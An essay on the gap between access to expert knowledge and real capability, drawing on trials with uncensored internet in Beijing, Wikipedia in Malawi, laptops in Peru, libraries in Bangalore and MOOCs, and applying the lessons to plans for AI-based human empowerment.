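# Why access to expertise rarely raises capability, and what follows for AI empowerment

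## Access, uptake and capability

Since the late nineteenth century, public libraries, the internet, free university courses and now AI models have each made expert knowledge nearly free. Each time, many people expected ordinary people to become far more capable. Researchers in education, health and economics have often found a wide gap between having such a resource and becoming able to do something with it. Some current plans for managing AI depend on closing that gap, because they rely on AI to make people better at reasoning and at overseeing AI systems.

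People have had high hopes for free libraries, online education and, more recently, AI models. In December 1889 the industrialist Andrew Carnegie ranked a free library first among the gifts one could make to a community, in an essay reprinted in Arthur Bostwick's *The Library and Society*. On 4 April 2001 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced open courseware (lecture notes, videos and assignments, free to all but without teaching or enrolment). Its president, Charles Vest, hoped that other universities would follow and so raise the quality of learning and of life "around the globe", according to MIT News' *MIT to make nearly all course materials available free*. That June, MIT News quoted Vest describing the internet as "a force for openness and opportunity". In January 2013 the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that nothing had more potential to lift people out of poverty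 than online higher education, as quoted in Physics Today's *New York Times tracks and highlights the evolution*. The newest form of such education was the massive open online course (MOOC), a university course that anyone may join, usually free. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have had similar hopes for AI models, which answer questions on almost any subject in plain language.

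Carnegie and Vest were more careful than this makes them sound. Carnegie wanted to help "the industrious and ambitious", and he praised the Pratt Library in Baltimore for supplying aspiring people with books they were already "anxious to obtain". Vest told reporters that MIT was not putting an MIT education on the web, and that "Real education requires interaction". Ten years later MIT OpenCourseWare's *Celebrating a Decade of Open Sharing* estimated that the programme had shared its materials with 100 million people, and announced a goal to "reach a billion minds" in the next decade. MIT could have met that goal by distributing materials, whether or not anyone learned from them.

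*Access* means that a resource is available to a person for little or no money or effort. *Uptake* is the share of people with access who use the resource. *Dose* is how much a user uses it, compared with the amount needed for a benefit. *Capability* is what a person or an institution can reliably do or decide well (the word never refers here to the power of an AI model). Carnegie reported that the Pratt Library had 37,196 registered readers and had lent 430,217 books in a year. The number of readers divided by the population of Baltimore gives the uptake. The loans come to nearly twelve per reader, but working out the dose would also require knowing how many books it takes to learn a subject such as surveying. Neither figure shows whether the readers' capability rose.

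### Sen's conversion factors

In his work on poverty, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished having a thing from being able to do something with it. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used a bicycle to illustrate what a standard of living consists of. A bicycle is a commodity that provides transportation. This gives the owner the capability to move about in a way he could not before, which may in turn give him pleasure. Sen argued that the standard of living consists of the capability. Ownership is the wrong measure because it "does not tell us what the person can, in fact, do", since an owner with a disability may be unable to ride. Pleasure is also the wrong measure, because a cheerful man may be happy without being able to go anywhere.

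Whether a bicycle gives someone mobility depends on "conversion factors", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines as the degree to which a person can turn a resource into something she actually does or is. Philosophers usually sort them into three groups. Personal factors belong to the individual, such as whether she has learned to cycle. Social factors include law and custom, such as whether a society lets women ride. Environmental factors include roads. Sen wrote mainly about tangible goods, but *The Capability Approach* allows for other resources, and these groups also apply fairly well to knowledge. A free statistics course does little for a person who reads poorly, whose employer will not let her act on what she has learned, or whose internet connection fails every evening.

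Capability in Sen's sense is an opportunity, and people keep it when they decline to use it. A citizen who could easily vote but stays at home still has the capability to vote, and a cyclist who leaves the bicycle in the shed can still ride it tomorrow. Expertise is different because people have to put in most of the use before they gain the capability. Somebody who never opens a statistics course has the opportunity to learn, which is worth something, and she may have good reasons for spending her time otherwise, but she will not be able to do statistics tomorrow. Low uptake and a low dose therefore matter much more for expertise than for bicycles.

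### The conversion chain

The *conversion chain* is the series of steps between access and capability. For example, a shopkeeper who loses money every month might have a free bookkeeping course on her phone and an AI model that can explain any part of it.

She must first want to know, which means seeing the losses as a problem that knowledge could help solve, rather than as bad luck or the fault of the new supermarket. Then she must start, on an evening when she could be doing something else. She must also persist, because bookkeeping takes weeks to learn and the first lesson will not show her where the money goes. Sooner or later she will need help with her own shop. To get a useful answer she will probably have to include her rent, prices and unsold stock in the question, because "Why am I losing money?" will get her a general one. She then has to recognise whether the answer is good, which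 is hardest for the people who know least. She must also act on it, and she may not for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as having to drop a line of goods that her brother-in-law supplies. Finally, she must keep the skill if she is to manage next year without the same help.

Health researchers have drawn chains of this sort for decades. In 1978 T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization argued that the usual measures of health coverage focused too narrowly on access, according to *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* lists his stages: the people for whom a service is available, those who can use it, those who are willing to, those who do, and those who receive effective care. *Insurance coverage does not guarantee access to high-quality health care services*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health research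 agency, describes a similar argument that John Eisenberg and Elaine Power made about American health insurance in 2000. They compared the losses between having insurance and getting good care to "voltage drops" in an electrical circuit, and stressed that people have to take up the insurance they are offered. Expertise is a harder case, because a nurse or doctor takes a patient through much of the chain, while a person with access to a free course has to get through most of it alone.

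### Multiplying the steps

The arithmetic of the chain is simple. Let p₁ be the share of people with access who want to know, p₂ the share of *those* who start, p₃ the share of starters who persist, and so on to p₇, the share who keep the skill among those who acted on what they learned. The share who benefit is then

B = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

Each share after the first is conditional, counting only people who passed every earlier step, because the same people often pass several steps. If half of a group would persist and the same half would ask well, then half the group passes both steps. Multiplying the two overall shares would wrongly give a quarter.

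Suppose that 1,000 people get free access to a course and an AI tutor. The shares below are invented.

| Step | Share who pass, of those who reached it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to know | 80% | 800 |
| Starting | 75% | 600 |
| Persisting | 50% | 300 |
| Asking well | 80% | 240 |
| Recognising a good answer | 75% | 180 |
| Acting on it | 75% | 135 |
| Keeping the skill | 60% | 81 |

At least half of the people who reach each step pass it, and at most steps three quarters or more do, yet only 81 of the 1,000 end up more capable. If a better AI tutor completely fixed two steps, so that everyone who persists asks well and recognises a good answer, the total would rise by two thirds, to 135. More than 860 people would still miss out, most of them because they dropped out before the quality of the answers could affect them. Even if 90% of people passed each of the seven steps, fewer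 than half would reach the end.

HIV treatment is a real case with fewer steps. According to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics*, 88% of people living with HIV in 2025 knew that they had it, 89% of those were getting treatment, and the treatment had suppressed the virus in 95% of those. Together, these figures mean that the virus was suppressed in 74% of all people living with HIV, with a range of uncertainty from 64% to 86%. The United Nations' earlier target of 90% at each step was equivalent to 73% overall, according to *Human immunodeficiency virus care cascade among sub-populations in Rakai, Uganda*. So most people can get through every step of a chain. This chain is short, a pill works whether or not the patient understands it, and a great deal of money goes into keeping people in care. By UNAIDS's estimate, low- and middle-income countries had US$17.6 billion to spend on fighting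 AIDS at the end of 2025.

The formula has limits, and some of them favour the optimists. B is an average over everyone with access, and it gives the same weight to a person who learns to balance a till and a person who goes on to found an industry. Carnegie is the obvious example. As a boy in Pittsburgh he borrowed books from a Colonel Anderson, who had opened his library of four hundred volumes to local boys, and he traced his own library-building to those Saturday afternoons. A resource that helps one reader in a thousand may be well worth having if that reader is Carnegie. (It was a poor basis for guessing what libraries would do for the other 999.)

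The formula also assumes that nobody can skip a step, and people often do. The shopkeeper's niece may do the course and tell her the answer. A traveller who looks up the word for "pharmacy" doesn't need to remember it next year. People can also pass a step partially, since half a course can teach a useful part of the skill. And the shares may change when someone intervenes. If reminders double the number of people who start, the new starters will probably be less keen than the old ones, and a smaller share of them will persist. The formula is therefore more reliable for describing what happened than for predicting what fixing a step would do.

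### The effect of the offer and the effect on users

The measured effect of a free resource can differ greatly depending on whose results are counted. The *effect of the offer*, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average effect on everyone offered the resource, whether or not they use it. The *effect on users* is the average effect on those who use it.

Education researchers usually report test-score effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In another invented example, a trial offers a free mathematics course to 1,000 students chosen at random and withholds it from 1,000 others. Of the students offered the course, 200 use it and gain 0.3 SD each, while the other 800 gain nothing. The average effect of the offer is therefore a fifth of the effect on users, or 0.06 SD. Conversely, dividing the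 effect of the offer by the uptake rate gives the effect on users, provided that the offer does nothing for people who ignore it and that the comparison group cannot get the course elsewhere.

Comparing the 200 users with the 800 non-users, instead of running a trial, would probably overstate the course's effect, because students who sign up for extra mathematics tend to be better at it already. If the users would have scored 0.4 SD higher than the others without the course, the comparison shows a gap of 0.7 SD, more than twice the course's effect on them and nearly twelve times the effect of the offer. Carnegie made a similar comparison in 1889, when he judged the 37,000 frequenters of the Pratt Library to be worth more to Baltimore than all the "inert, lazy, and hopelessly-poor" in the nation. The library may have improved its readers, but by his own account they were already aspiring people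 before they used it.

A student deciding whether to take the course should consider its effect on users, while a ministry deciding whether to put it online should consider the effect of offering it. The student should also bear in mind that the people who chose the course may be the ones it suits best. A course that costs almost nothing to copy can be good value even if the effect of offering it is only 0.06 SD, but an effect that small rules out the claim that releasing the course will transform a country's students.

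### Empowerment and delegation

An *empowerment strategy* is a plan to use AI to make people better at judging and deciding for themselves. The alternative is *delegation*, which means letting the AI judge or decide for them. Using an AI model to learn to read her accounts would empower the shopkeeper, whereas having it keep the accounts and reorder the stock would be delegation. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a model that recommends and a shopkeeper who approves. Such an arrangement is closer to delegation if she can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one, because her approval is then a formality.

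Delegation avoids much of the chain. The shopkeeper does not have to stick with a course or retain a skill, and if the model is good, she may be better off than any amount of study would have made her. But she depends on the model being right and working in her interest, and she has little way to check either.

For a shop this may be a reasonable trade-off, but people who think about the long-term future expect governments and companies to make decisions about advanced AI in the coming years that will be hard to reverse. They worry that people who hand over their judgement to systems with subtly wrong aims might lose the ability to notice that the aims are wrong. This is one reason some of them favour empowerment, including Forethought, a research organisation that has proposed AI tools to improve human reasoning. A serious objection is that if AI systems come to judge much better than people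 do, keeping people in charge of every decision will make decisions worse and slower.

An empowerment strategy works only as far as people get through the conversion chain, and how far they need to get depends on whom the strategy is meant to help. A plan to improve the general public's reasoning depends on how the offer affects millions of people. A plan aimed at a few hundred officials and engineers could succeed even if the average user gained nothing, so long as those few wanted the help and were free to act on it. Delegation still requires capability, because someone has to decide what to hand over and notice when it goes wrong.

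## What people look for when access is free

Wanting to know, the first step of the conversion chain, is hard to observe. Someone who never looks something up may not care about it, or may lack the money, internet connection or time. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people access and recording what they look for. Economists have done this in China, Malawi and Peru, with uncensored internet, Wikipedia, home broadband and school laptops. Most people used what they were given, some heavily, but few used it to find the knowledge the researchers thought they most needed.

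### Uncensored internet in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and the *New York Times*, through a system known as the Great Firewall. In 2015, tools for getting around it were free or cost up to US$25 a month, and no law explicitly regulated their use, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, one of them top-ranked and reputedly the most liberal in the country. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get past China's internet censorship. They then randomly chose two thirds of the other 1,476 to get one of the best such tools on the market free for 18 months, and gave the rest nothing. The tool took less than a minute to set up, and it let the researchers see which foreign websites its users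 visited.

Only 55% of the students who got the anti-censorship tool without further encouragement ever activated it, despite repeated reminders. Missed messages don't explain this, because the researchers also offered some students a free premium account with Youku, a Chinese video service similar to Netflix, at the same time and through the same channels, and 86% of them activated it within a week. Active users of the anti-censorship tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, with Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter at the top of the list. But fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news, which Chen and Yang defined as visiting a foreign news site more than twice a week, and the habit did not become more common over time.

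Fewer than 1% of these students said they were unaware of censorship. But they disagreed about how much it hid, and many doubted that a foreign report would add much to a domestic report of the same event. Students who had bought a tool before the experiment expected to learn more from foreign news than other students did. In a companion study, students who lacked uncensored access guessed that people who had never used such a tool would do as well on news quizzes as people who had.

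Chen and Yang also gave two thirds of the students with free access four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they sent newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out that foreign and domestic outlets often reported sensitive events differently. The newsletters had little effect on what students read. For the next two months, the researchers sent four quizzes whose answers students could find within minutes from the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, and paid US$2.50 for each success. Encouraged students who had activated the tool were soon reading the paper for 5.6 minutes a week.

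Students kept reading after the payments stopped in March 2016, more than a year before the experiment ended. Encouraged students still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the paper than students with access alone, counting everyone who never activated the tool as spending no time. This is a small difference, but American subscribers spent only 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's website. The students also read more when there was more to find. In the week that news broke of the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore wealth, they spent 157% more time on the site than in an average week.

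By the end, encouraged students were willing to pay about a third more for uncensored access than at the start, and 23% of them bought a subscription with their own money, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. Some of this demand was unrelated to news, since nearly 21% of the students with access alone also meant to keep it, presumably for Google, social media and entertainment.

The reading changed what students knew and thought. Encouraged students could answer almost one more question than other students, out of seven about recent events that Chinese media had not covered. They did no better or worse on events the media had covered. Their trust in the central government was 21% lower than other students'. While 21% of other students planned on graduate school abroad, the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among encouraged students. They were no more likely to join protests.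 More information did not always make them more accurate. When the researchers offered money for good forecasts, encouraged students predicted faster American growth than the control group, whose guesses were already too high. They were about as confident as before.

Little of this knowledge reached other people. The students lived four to a room, so Chen and Yang could test whether informed students' roommates learned anything from them. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In an earlier draft, Chen and Yang said the figure was low mainly because uninformed students "do not know what and when to ask". The informed student therefore has to raise the subject, but she tends to assume that her roommates have already heard about it. Fear of passing on sensitive news may also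 have played a part, but it is probably not the main reason, because other researchers found a similar rate, about 10%, for politically neutral information among Harvard undergraduates.

Chen and Yang used these figures to simulate wider access. In their model, giving the tool to many more students leaves most of them uninformed, but giving every student both the tool and the encouragement eventually informs practically all of them. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, which is doubtful. Yang, who grew up in China, pointed out in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that a generation of students had only known a censored internet, and that this could keep their demand for foreign information low.

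### Wikipedia in Malawian boarding schools

*Restricted Access* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza, 2022) reports an experiment from the 2017–18 school year with students who had far less to read. Students at four government boarding schools in Malawi had no internet during term and small libraries of mostly set textbooks. The researchers randomly chose 301 of the 1,508 students in the last three years of school and let them read Wikipedia, but no other website, in a supervised classroom in the evenings and at weekends. Each of the 301 drew a username from a hat, so nobody could link students to the pages they read.

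All 301 people offered access came at least once. On average, they spent 29 hours on Wikipedia over the year and opened 878 different pages. Because everyone took up the offer, its effect is the same as the effect on users, which is unusual.

English exam scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Students who started below the median gained 0.20, and those above it gained nothing, perhaps because their English was already good. Low achievers also gained 0.14 in biology, though the average gain in that subject, 0.06, could be due to chance. The students spent only 22% of their time on topics from the syllabus. This hardly mattered for English, since reading an article about a footballer is also practice, and a student could improve without deciding to study the language. In biology, students knew from the syllabus and the coming exam what they needed to find out.

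The same students learned nothing measurable about HIV, the leading cause of death in their country. In *Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education* (2026), Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom report what happened when they asked about four facts that young Malawians often get wrong:

- how many days a woman is fertile in each menstrual cycle;
- how likely a person is to catch HIV from having unprotected sex once with an infected partner (the true figure is below 1%);
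- whether treatment prevents an infected person from passing on the virus (it does, almost completely);
- whether older men are more likely to be infected than younger ones (they are).

Mistaken beliefs about HIV can be dangerous. People who believe that a single exposure makes infection certain may see no point in being careful afterwards. People who don't know that treatment protects their partners have less reason to get tested. And a girl who thinks all men are equally risky has no reason to avoid older ones.

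Wikipedia had the answers to all four questions, but at the end of the school year fewer than 5% of students answered any given HIV question correctly, whether or not they had used Wikipedia. About two thirds thought that one act of unprotected sex with an infected partner was certain to transmit the virus. The researchers then gave every student a sheet with three of the questions but not the answers. When they asked again, mostly two to five weeks later, the students did no better on HIV.

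Five to seven years after the experiment, the researchers tracked down 85% of the former students they had surveyed. Most now had smartphones and used the internet often. On each HIV question, at most 15% of them answered correctly, and those who had once had Wikipedia did no better than the rest. The researchers also found no sign in the survey that the Wikipedia group had behaved more cautiously. For example, they were about as likely as the others to have had unprotected sex in the past month.

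One of the two reasons Derksen and colleagues give is false certainty. At the end of the school year, more than 95% of the students who answered wrongly were certain they were right, and in the follow-up the figure was still 87%. A student who is sure of her answer has no reason to check it, even when she is given a printed sheet of questions. Some of the false beliefs came from sources that students had good reason to trust. Schools and health campaigns had often stressed the dangers of sex, and one school textbook described a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

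The students' certainty is a little puzzling, because when the researchers asked where they had learned their answers about HIV, they most often said they had guessed. They may have absorbed the belief without remembering where, or some may have claimed more certainty than they felt. But their answers clustered on the same few errors, and random guesses would have been more spread out.

The other reason is distraction. Students spent about 7% of their browsing time on pages about sex and sexuality, and "Sexual Intercourse" was the most popular page. But the average student spent 54 minutes on pages about sexual activities and only six on pages about HIV. Distraction may also explain why Wikipedia didn't help with fertility, where no single myth dominated and students were somewhat less sure of themselves. Girls without Wikipedia learned slightly more between the two surveys than girls with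 it, apparently by asking their teachers, although the researchers tested so many outcomes that this difference could be chance.

During the follow-up survey, the researchers told everyone two of the answers. They read out a statement, which they attributed to the United Nations, that people whose treatment has made the virus undetectable cannot transmit it. Afterwards, 53% answered the question about treatment correctly. The researchers also read out a Twitter user's post that put the chance of transmission at about 0.1% per act, and the share who answered that question correctly rose from 2% to 13%.

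Telling people worked because it did not depend on their asking. Someone else had already decided that the fact was important and that the listener probably had it wrong. It is less clear how well it worked, because the researchers changed the wording of the treatment question to match the statement and retested people after only a 15-minute break. The United Nations and Twitter statements also covered different facts, so greater trust in the United Nations may not fully explain the gap between 53% and 13%. Derksen and colleagues cite better evidence of lasting effects from trials in Kenya and Botswana, where telling teenage girls about the risks of different partners changed whom they chose and reduced pregnancies.

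Other economists have found that the spread of the internet across Africa increased basic knowledge of HIV and contraception. These findings need not contradict the Malawian results, because they concern facts that most people accept once they hear them, such as how the virus spreads. Someone who has never heard such a fact can pick it up in passing, but someone who is certain of the opposite may read past it or never open the page.

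### Home internet and school laptops in Peru

Unlike the Malawian students, who could visit only Wikipedia, the children in a trial in Lima had the whole internet apart from some blocked adult sites. Malamud, Cueto and colleagues (2018), in *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?*, gave laptops by lottery to 540 children in grades 3 to 5 at low-achieving state primary schools. A year later they offered 354 of them free high-speed internet at home, along with training sessions and a manual, which pointed the children to the education ministry's websites, Wikipedia and Khan Academy (a site with free lessons and exercises).

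After five months, the children with internet scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a test of internet skills than children without laptops, and 0.26 higher than children who had only the laptop. They did no better in mathematics, reading, cognitive tests or school grades. The researchers could rule out gains of more than 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.13 in reading.

To find out why, they asked more than 800 children what they had done in the previous 24 hours. Children with a laptop and internet spent 13 minutes a day longer on a computer than children with neither, over 60% more. They spent about eight minutes less on homework but about seven minutes more doing homework on a computer, so they may only have moved some of it to the screen or finished it faster. Compared with children who had only the laptop, they watched almost 30 minutes less television and played computer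 games for eight minutes more.

The laptops' records show that the children used them on about 40% of days just after receiving them in mid-2011, but on only 16% by December. Their interest revived when they got internet access a year later, then faded again. Among the children whose internet records the researchers recovered, entertainment was the largest category of use, closely followed by communication. They visited Facebook, YouTube and Twitter most, and opened sites for learning or information much less often.

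Thirteen minutes a day is about an hour and a half a week. The Malawian students spent an hour and twenty minutes a week on Wikipedia, and their English improved. This suggests that how the children used their time mattered more than how much they spent. In both places, people acquired the skills they needed for any use of the resource, which were reading English in Malawi and operating a computer in Lima.

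The comparison is rough. The Malawian students were teenagers reading in a language they would be examined in, while the children in Lima were around ten. The Lima result also does not rule out a reading gain as large as 0.10 standard deviations, the average gain in English in Malawi. More than 40% of the Lima children not offered internet had it at home anyway, and many others went to internet cafés. The offer raised the share of children reported to have used the internet anywhere in the past week by only six percentage points. The trial therefore measured the value of more convenient access better than the value of having any access.

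The laptops in Lima came from One Laptop per Child, which a team at the MIT Media Lab designed with an emphasis on self-directed learning. Peru's government adopted the programme nationally in 2009. It gave a laptop to every student in 296 randomly chosen rural primary schools, while 235 comparison schools received almost none until 2011. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed these 531 schools and their students through ten years of official records.

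The researchers found that the laptops had no significant effect on test results in primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment. Students got better at using computers but did no better on tests of cognitive skills. They may also have progressed through school slightly more slowly. Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues' summary of the research, *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (2025), reports that the share finishing on time fell by 2.2 percentage points in primary school and 3.1 in secondary school, though as many students finished in the end. The comparison schools later got some laptops too, about one for every three students by 2016, which would shrink any difference between the groups. But they had so few at the start that a large benefit should still have been visible.

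The teachers received some training, but their own digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class. This probably mattered a great deal. In 2009 only 14% of Peru's second-graders met the national standard in mathematics, and 23% in reading. A seven-year-old who can barely read does not know which exercise would help him. His teacher may know, but can only set that exercise on the laptop if she is comfortable using it.

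No group of schools in the trial had better-prepared teachers, so we can't tell from it how much such teachers would have achieved. There is some evidence that internet access in Peruvian schools, rather than homes, raised learning, and Malamud and colleagues suggest that schools may supervise its use more closely. The biology syllabus in Malawi and the paid quizzes in Beijing gave students something to look for, while the Peruvian students mostly had to think of something themselves.

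### Why people did not look

All four experiments fit a simple rule, which is that people search for what they know they lack and expect to value. It can be written as an inequality. A person looks something up if

d × v > k

Here d is her own estimate of the chance that she is wrong or missing something, v is how much she thinks fixing that would be worth, and k is what she gives up by looking, including whatever else she could be doing with the same screen. Free access reduces k but does not directly change d or v.

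The Malawian students who were certain about HIV put d close to zero, so the product was close to zero too, even though the right answer might save their lives. The Beijing students knew that the government hid things from them, so their d was fairly high, but they set v too low because they expected foreign reports to add little. In Lima, k was higher than it looked because ten minutes on Khan Academy meant ten fewer minutes of a game.

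Low estimates of v can last indefinitely. Chen and Yang describe the problem with a model economists call the one-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler who wrongly believes that a machine pays badly never plays it, so he never sees the winnings that would change his mind. Similarly, a student who underrates foreign newspapers doesn't read them, and so doesn't learn their value. Four small payments got some students to try one, and many of them then kept reading it without being paid.

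Chen and Yang could not rule out other reasons why students kept reading. Students may have formed a habit, or the first visit may have been the hard part. But encouraged students also came to rate foreign news as more valuable and more trustworthy, which habit alone would not necessarily have caused.

AI models reduce k further, since asking one a question takes seconds, but they do not change d if they only answer what people ask. Users of a free AI fact-checker, for example, would probably ask mostly about claims they already doubted. Few would ask about things they were sure of, although false beliefs held with certainty are the ones they most need to check. A tool that raised the subject itself, as the researchers in Malawi did, would avoid this problem, but somebody would then have to decide which beliefs it should correct.

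Fear, the most obvious alternative to this rule, probably doesn't explain how the Beijing students used the tool. They were willing to criticise the government. When asked directly, 69% did not say that they completely trusted it, and the figure was almost the same when the researchers used a method that concealed individual answers. Most of those who used the tool visited pornographic sites at least once, although they knew it logged their browsing. The strongest evidence is that a few dollars was enough to get many of them to read sensitive news, which would be surprising if they had been seriously afraid. The evidence is weaker for the students who never activated the tool, about 30% even among those encouraged to, because the researchers could not observe what put them off. Fear cannot explain the results in Malawi, where browsing was anonymous and students read freely about subjects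 that are taboo there.

Distrust was one reason students in Beijing expected so little from foreign newspapers. It does not explain the results in Malawi, where students considered Wikipedia highly trustworthy. Most of those who had used it preferred it to their teachers and schoolbooks for information about safe sex.

*Difficulty* is a poor explanation in Beijing and Malawi. Students in Beijing received newsletters listing exactly which sites to visit, but hardly any visited them until they could earn money by doing so. In Malawi, students who could earn a reward for answering general-knowledge questions found the answers on Wikipedia. They also changed their minds quickly about HIV treatment once someone told them the facts, which suggests these were not too complicated. Difficulty is more plausible in Peru, where the children were younger and many read badly. On average, only about half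 of them attended the training sessions for the home laptops.

The Malawian students and the active users in Beijing had enough time, but they lacked a reason to spend a few minutes of it differently. The students had 29 hours and spent six minutes on HIV, and the Beijing users spent over an hour a day on foreign websites.

People sometimes deliberately avoid information because they don't want to hear bad news, but the Malawian students would have been avoiding mostly good news. The truth about HIV is less frightening than what they believed, since a single exposure seldom transmits the virus and treatment almost always prevents it from spreading. The exception is the risk from older men, which might well be unwelcome news to a girl who prefers them. In Beijing the news was often discouraging, yet students who had been encouraged to read the paper read more of it in the weeks when it published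 the most sensitive stories. They had been willing to read such news all along but had not thought it worth looking for.

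## Who starts, who persists and how much they use

Someone who wants to know something still has to start learning and keep at it. These steps are easier to observe than curiosity, because websites, libraries and teaching software record who uses them and for how long. In records for resources ranging from MIT's free lecture notes to AI reading tutors, many people with access never start, and most of those who start soon stop. The main exception is a library programme in Bangalore, which nearly every child used, though not often.

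### Open courseware

MIT designed OpenCourseWare mainly for teachers at other universities, but most visitors were not teachers. Of the 4,115 visitors who answered a survey for MIT OpenCourseWare's *2005 Program Evaluation Findings Report* (2006), 16% were educators, 32% were students and 47% were independent learners. The independent learners mostly wanted to add to their general knowledge, while the students most often wanted help with a course they were taking. By 2011 students had become the largest group, at 45%, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *2011 Program Evaluation Findings Summary* (2011). At MIT itself, 86% of students used the site, although they also had the lecturers.

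Typical use was light. In 2005 the average visit lasted nine minutes, and about 71% of visitors were new to the site. By October 2011 MIT had counted 127 million visits from an estimated 90 million visitors, or about 1.4 visits each. Some visitors were serious students, though. Among returning visitors who answered the 2005 survey, 41% came at least weekly. More than two thirds of all respondents had downloaded files, which they could study for hours without the site recording it. But an MIT course takes months of lectures and problem sets, and most visitors probably did far less than that.

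Nobody knows how much visitors to MIT OpenCourseWare learned. MIT's evaluations measured "impact" on learners by asking visitors about it, and in 2005, 80% of respondents rated it positive or extremely positive. Respondents were unusually likely to have visited before (61%, compared with 29% of all visitors). Stephen Carson, once the programme's external relations director, warned with Kanchanaraksa and other colleagues in *Impact of OpenCourseWare Publication on Higher Education Participation and Student Recruitment* (2012) that such results describe "a relatively engaged subset of users". Not requiring registration makes the site easy to use, but it also makes visitors very hard to find again and test.

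MIT has since relied on personal stories. MIT OpenCourseWare's *2019 Impact Report* (2019) says the programme's impact "is best described by" its users and collects 50 of their accounts. The programme's *2025 user survey results part 1* (2025) reports its first user survey in ten years. Of the roughly 5,240 people who chose to answer, 19% were female and half lived in the United States or India. Nearly 9% were 65 or older, up from 3.3% in 2015, and presumably few of those were training for a job.

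By the programme's 25th anniversary in April 2026, MIT put the number of users at more than 500 million, according to MIT News' *A bet that has paid off 500 million times over*. At the celebration, a high-school student credited an MIT workshop with helping him pass the knowledge test for private pilots. Stories like his show that some people benefit, and if one user in a thousand gained a valuable skill, that would be half a million people. But MIT has not measured the share who benefit, and its goals are still about reach. It once hoped to reach a billion people by 2021, has reached about half that number, and now aims to reach a billion in the next ten years.

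### School libraries in Bangalore

Researchers tested the users of a library programme in Bangalore's public primary schools. About 85% of the schools already had some sort of library, but it was often a few books in a cupboard, and only 6% had a librarian. The Akshara Foundation, a local charity, replaced these collections with books that suited the children's ages and the language curriculum, colour-coded into six levels of difficulty. Trained librarians lent out the books and ran storytelling and games in regular library periods. If a school had no space for a library, a librarian brought books from a nearby school.

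Borkum, He and Linden (2012), in *School Libraries and Language Skills in Indian Primary Schools*, randomly selected 386 schools and assigned about half of them to get the library programme. Uptake was high because the library was part of the timetable. In an average month of term, 81% of students visited. The average child made 2.4 visits a month and borrowed 1.3 books, or about 13 books over a ten-month school year. That is close to the number each reader borrowed from the Pratt Library, which Carnegie admired.

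After 16 months, the children with new libraries did no better in language than the others. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.13 standard deviations. They also found no effect on mathematics, science or attendance. The weakest and strongest quarters of students did not gain, nor did children in schools that had previously had no library.

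Borkum and colleagues attribute their result to students using the library too little. Other programmes in India had raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations or more, and they taught students with the new methods several times a week. J-PAL's *School Libraries and Language Skills in Indian Primary Schools*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in such trials, gives the same explanation. It is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The successful programmes also taught differently, often with a tutor or a computer working on specific skills, so frequency may not explain their success. Borkum and colleagues also used schools' characteristics to predict which would use the library most, and found no larger effect in those schools, though even these may have used it too little.

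The trial does show that uptake and dose are separate problems. Timetabled visits brought four fifths of the children to the library each month, a rate few free resources achieve, but this was not enough to improve their language scores.

### Massive open online courses

MOOCs offered more structure than open courseware, with lectures in sequence, computer-marked exercises and a certificate at the end. Users also had to register, so universities could count how many finished. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed every course that Harvard and MIT ran from 2012 to May 2018 on edX, the platform they had founded together. The data cover 5.6 million learners and 12.7 million registrations.

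In an average course, 52% of registrants never opened the course materials. Only a few per cent of those who opened them passed, and that share did not improve as the universities gained experience. In 2017–18 it was 3.1%, the lowest in the five years for which Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente give figures.

Defenders of MOOCs reply that many people never meant to finish. Registration is free, and someone who wants one lecture on the French Revolution has not failed if she watches it and leaves. Some evidence supports this. In the median course, only 3% of learners earned a certificate, but 20% viewed at least half of the chapters. Andrew Ho, a Harvard education researcher, told PBS that about 70% of participants already had a bachelor's degree, so most had little need of another qualification. Of the 200,000 participants who answered a survey, 39% were current or former teachers, who might pass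 on what they learned without finishing a course.

One way to test the reply is to look only at people who said at the start that they intended to finish, or who paid for the chance to earn a verified certificate. The table shows the percentage of each group that passed.

| Year | Everyone who opened the course | Said they intended to finish | Paid for the certificate track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
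| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

In 2017–18 people who said they meant to finish were about five times as likely to do so as participants in general, so the defenders are right that the 3% figure exaggerates the failure. But more than five in six of those people still did not finish. That share may be higher among everyone who intended to finish, since people who fill in a survey before a course are probably keener than those who skip it. The survey also did not identify about four fifths of those who passed that year as intending to finish.

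Those who paid were much more likely to finish, though about half of them still did not. Paying may have made them persist, or they may have paid because they were already confident of finishing. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's figures are consistent with both explanations.

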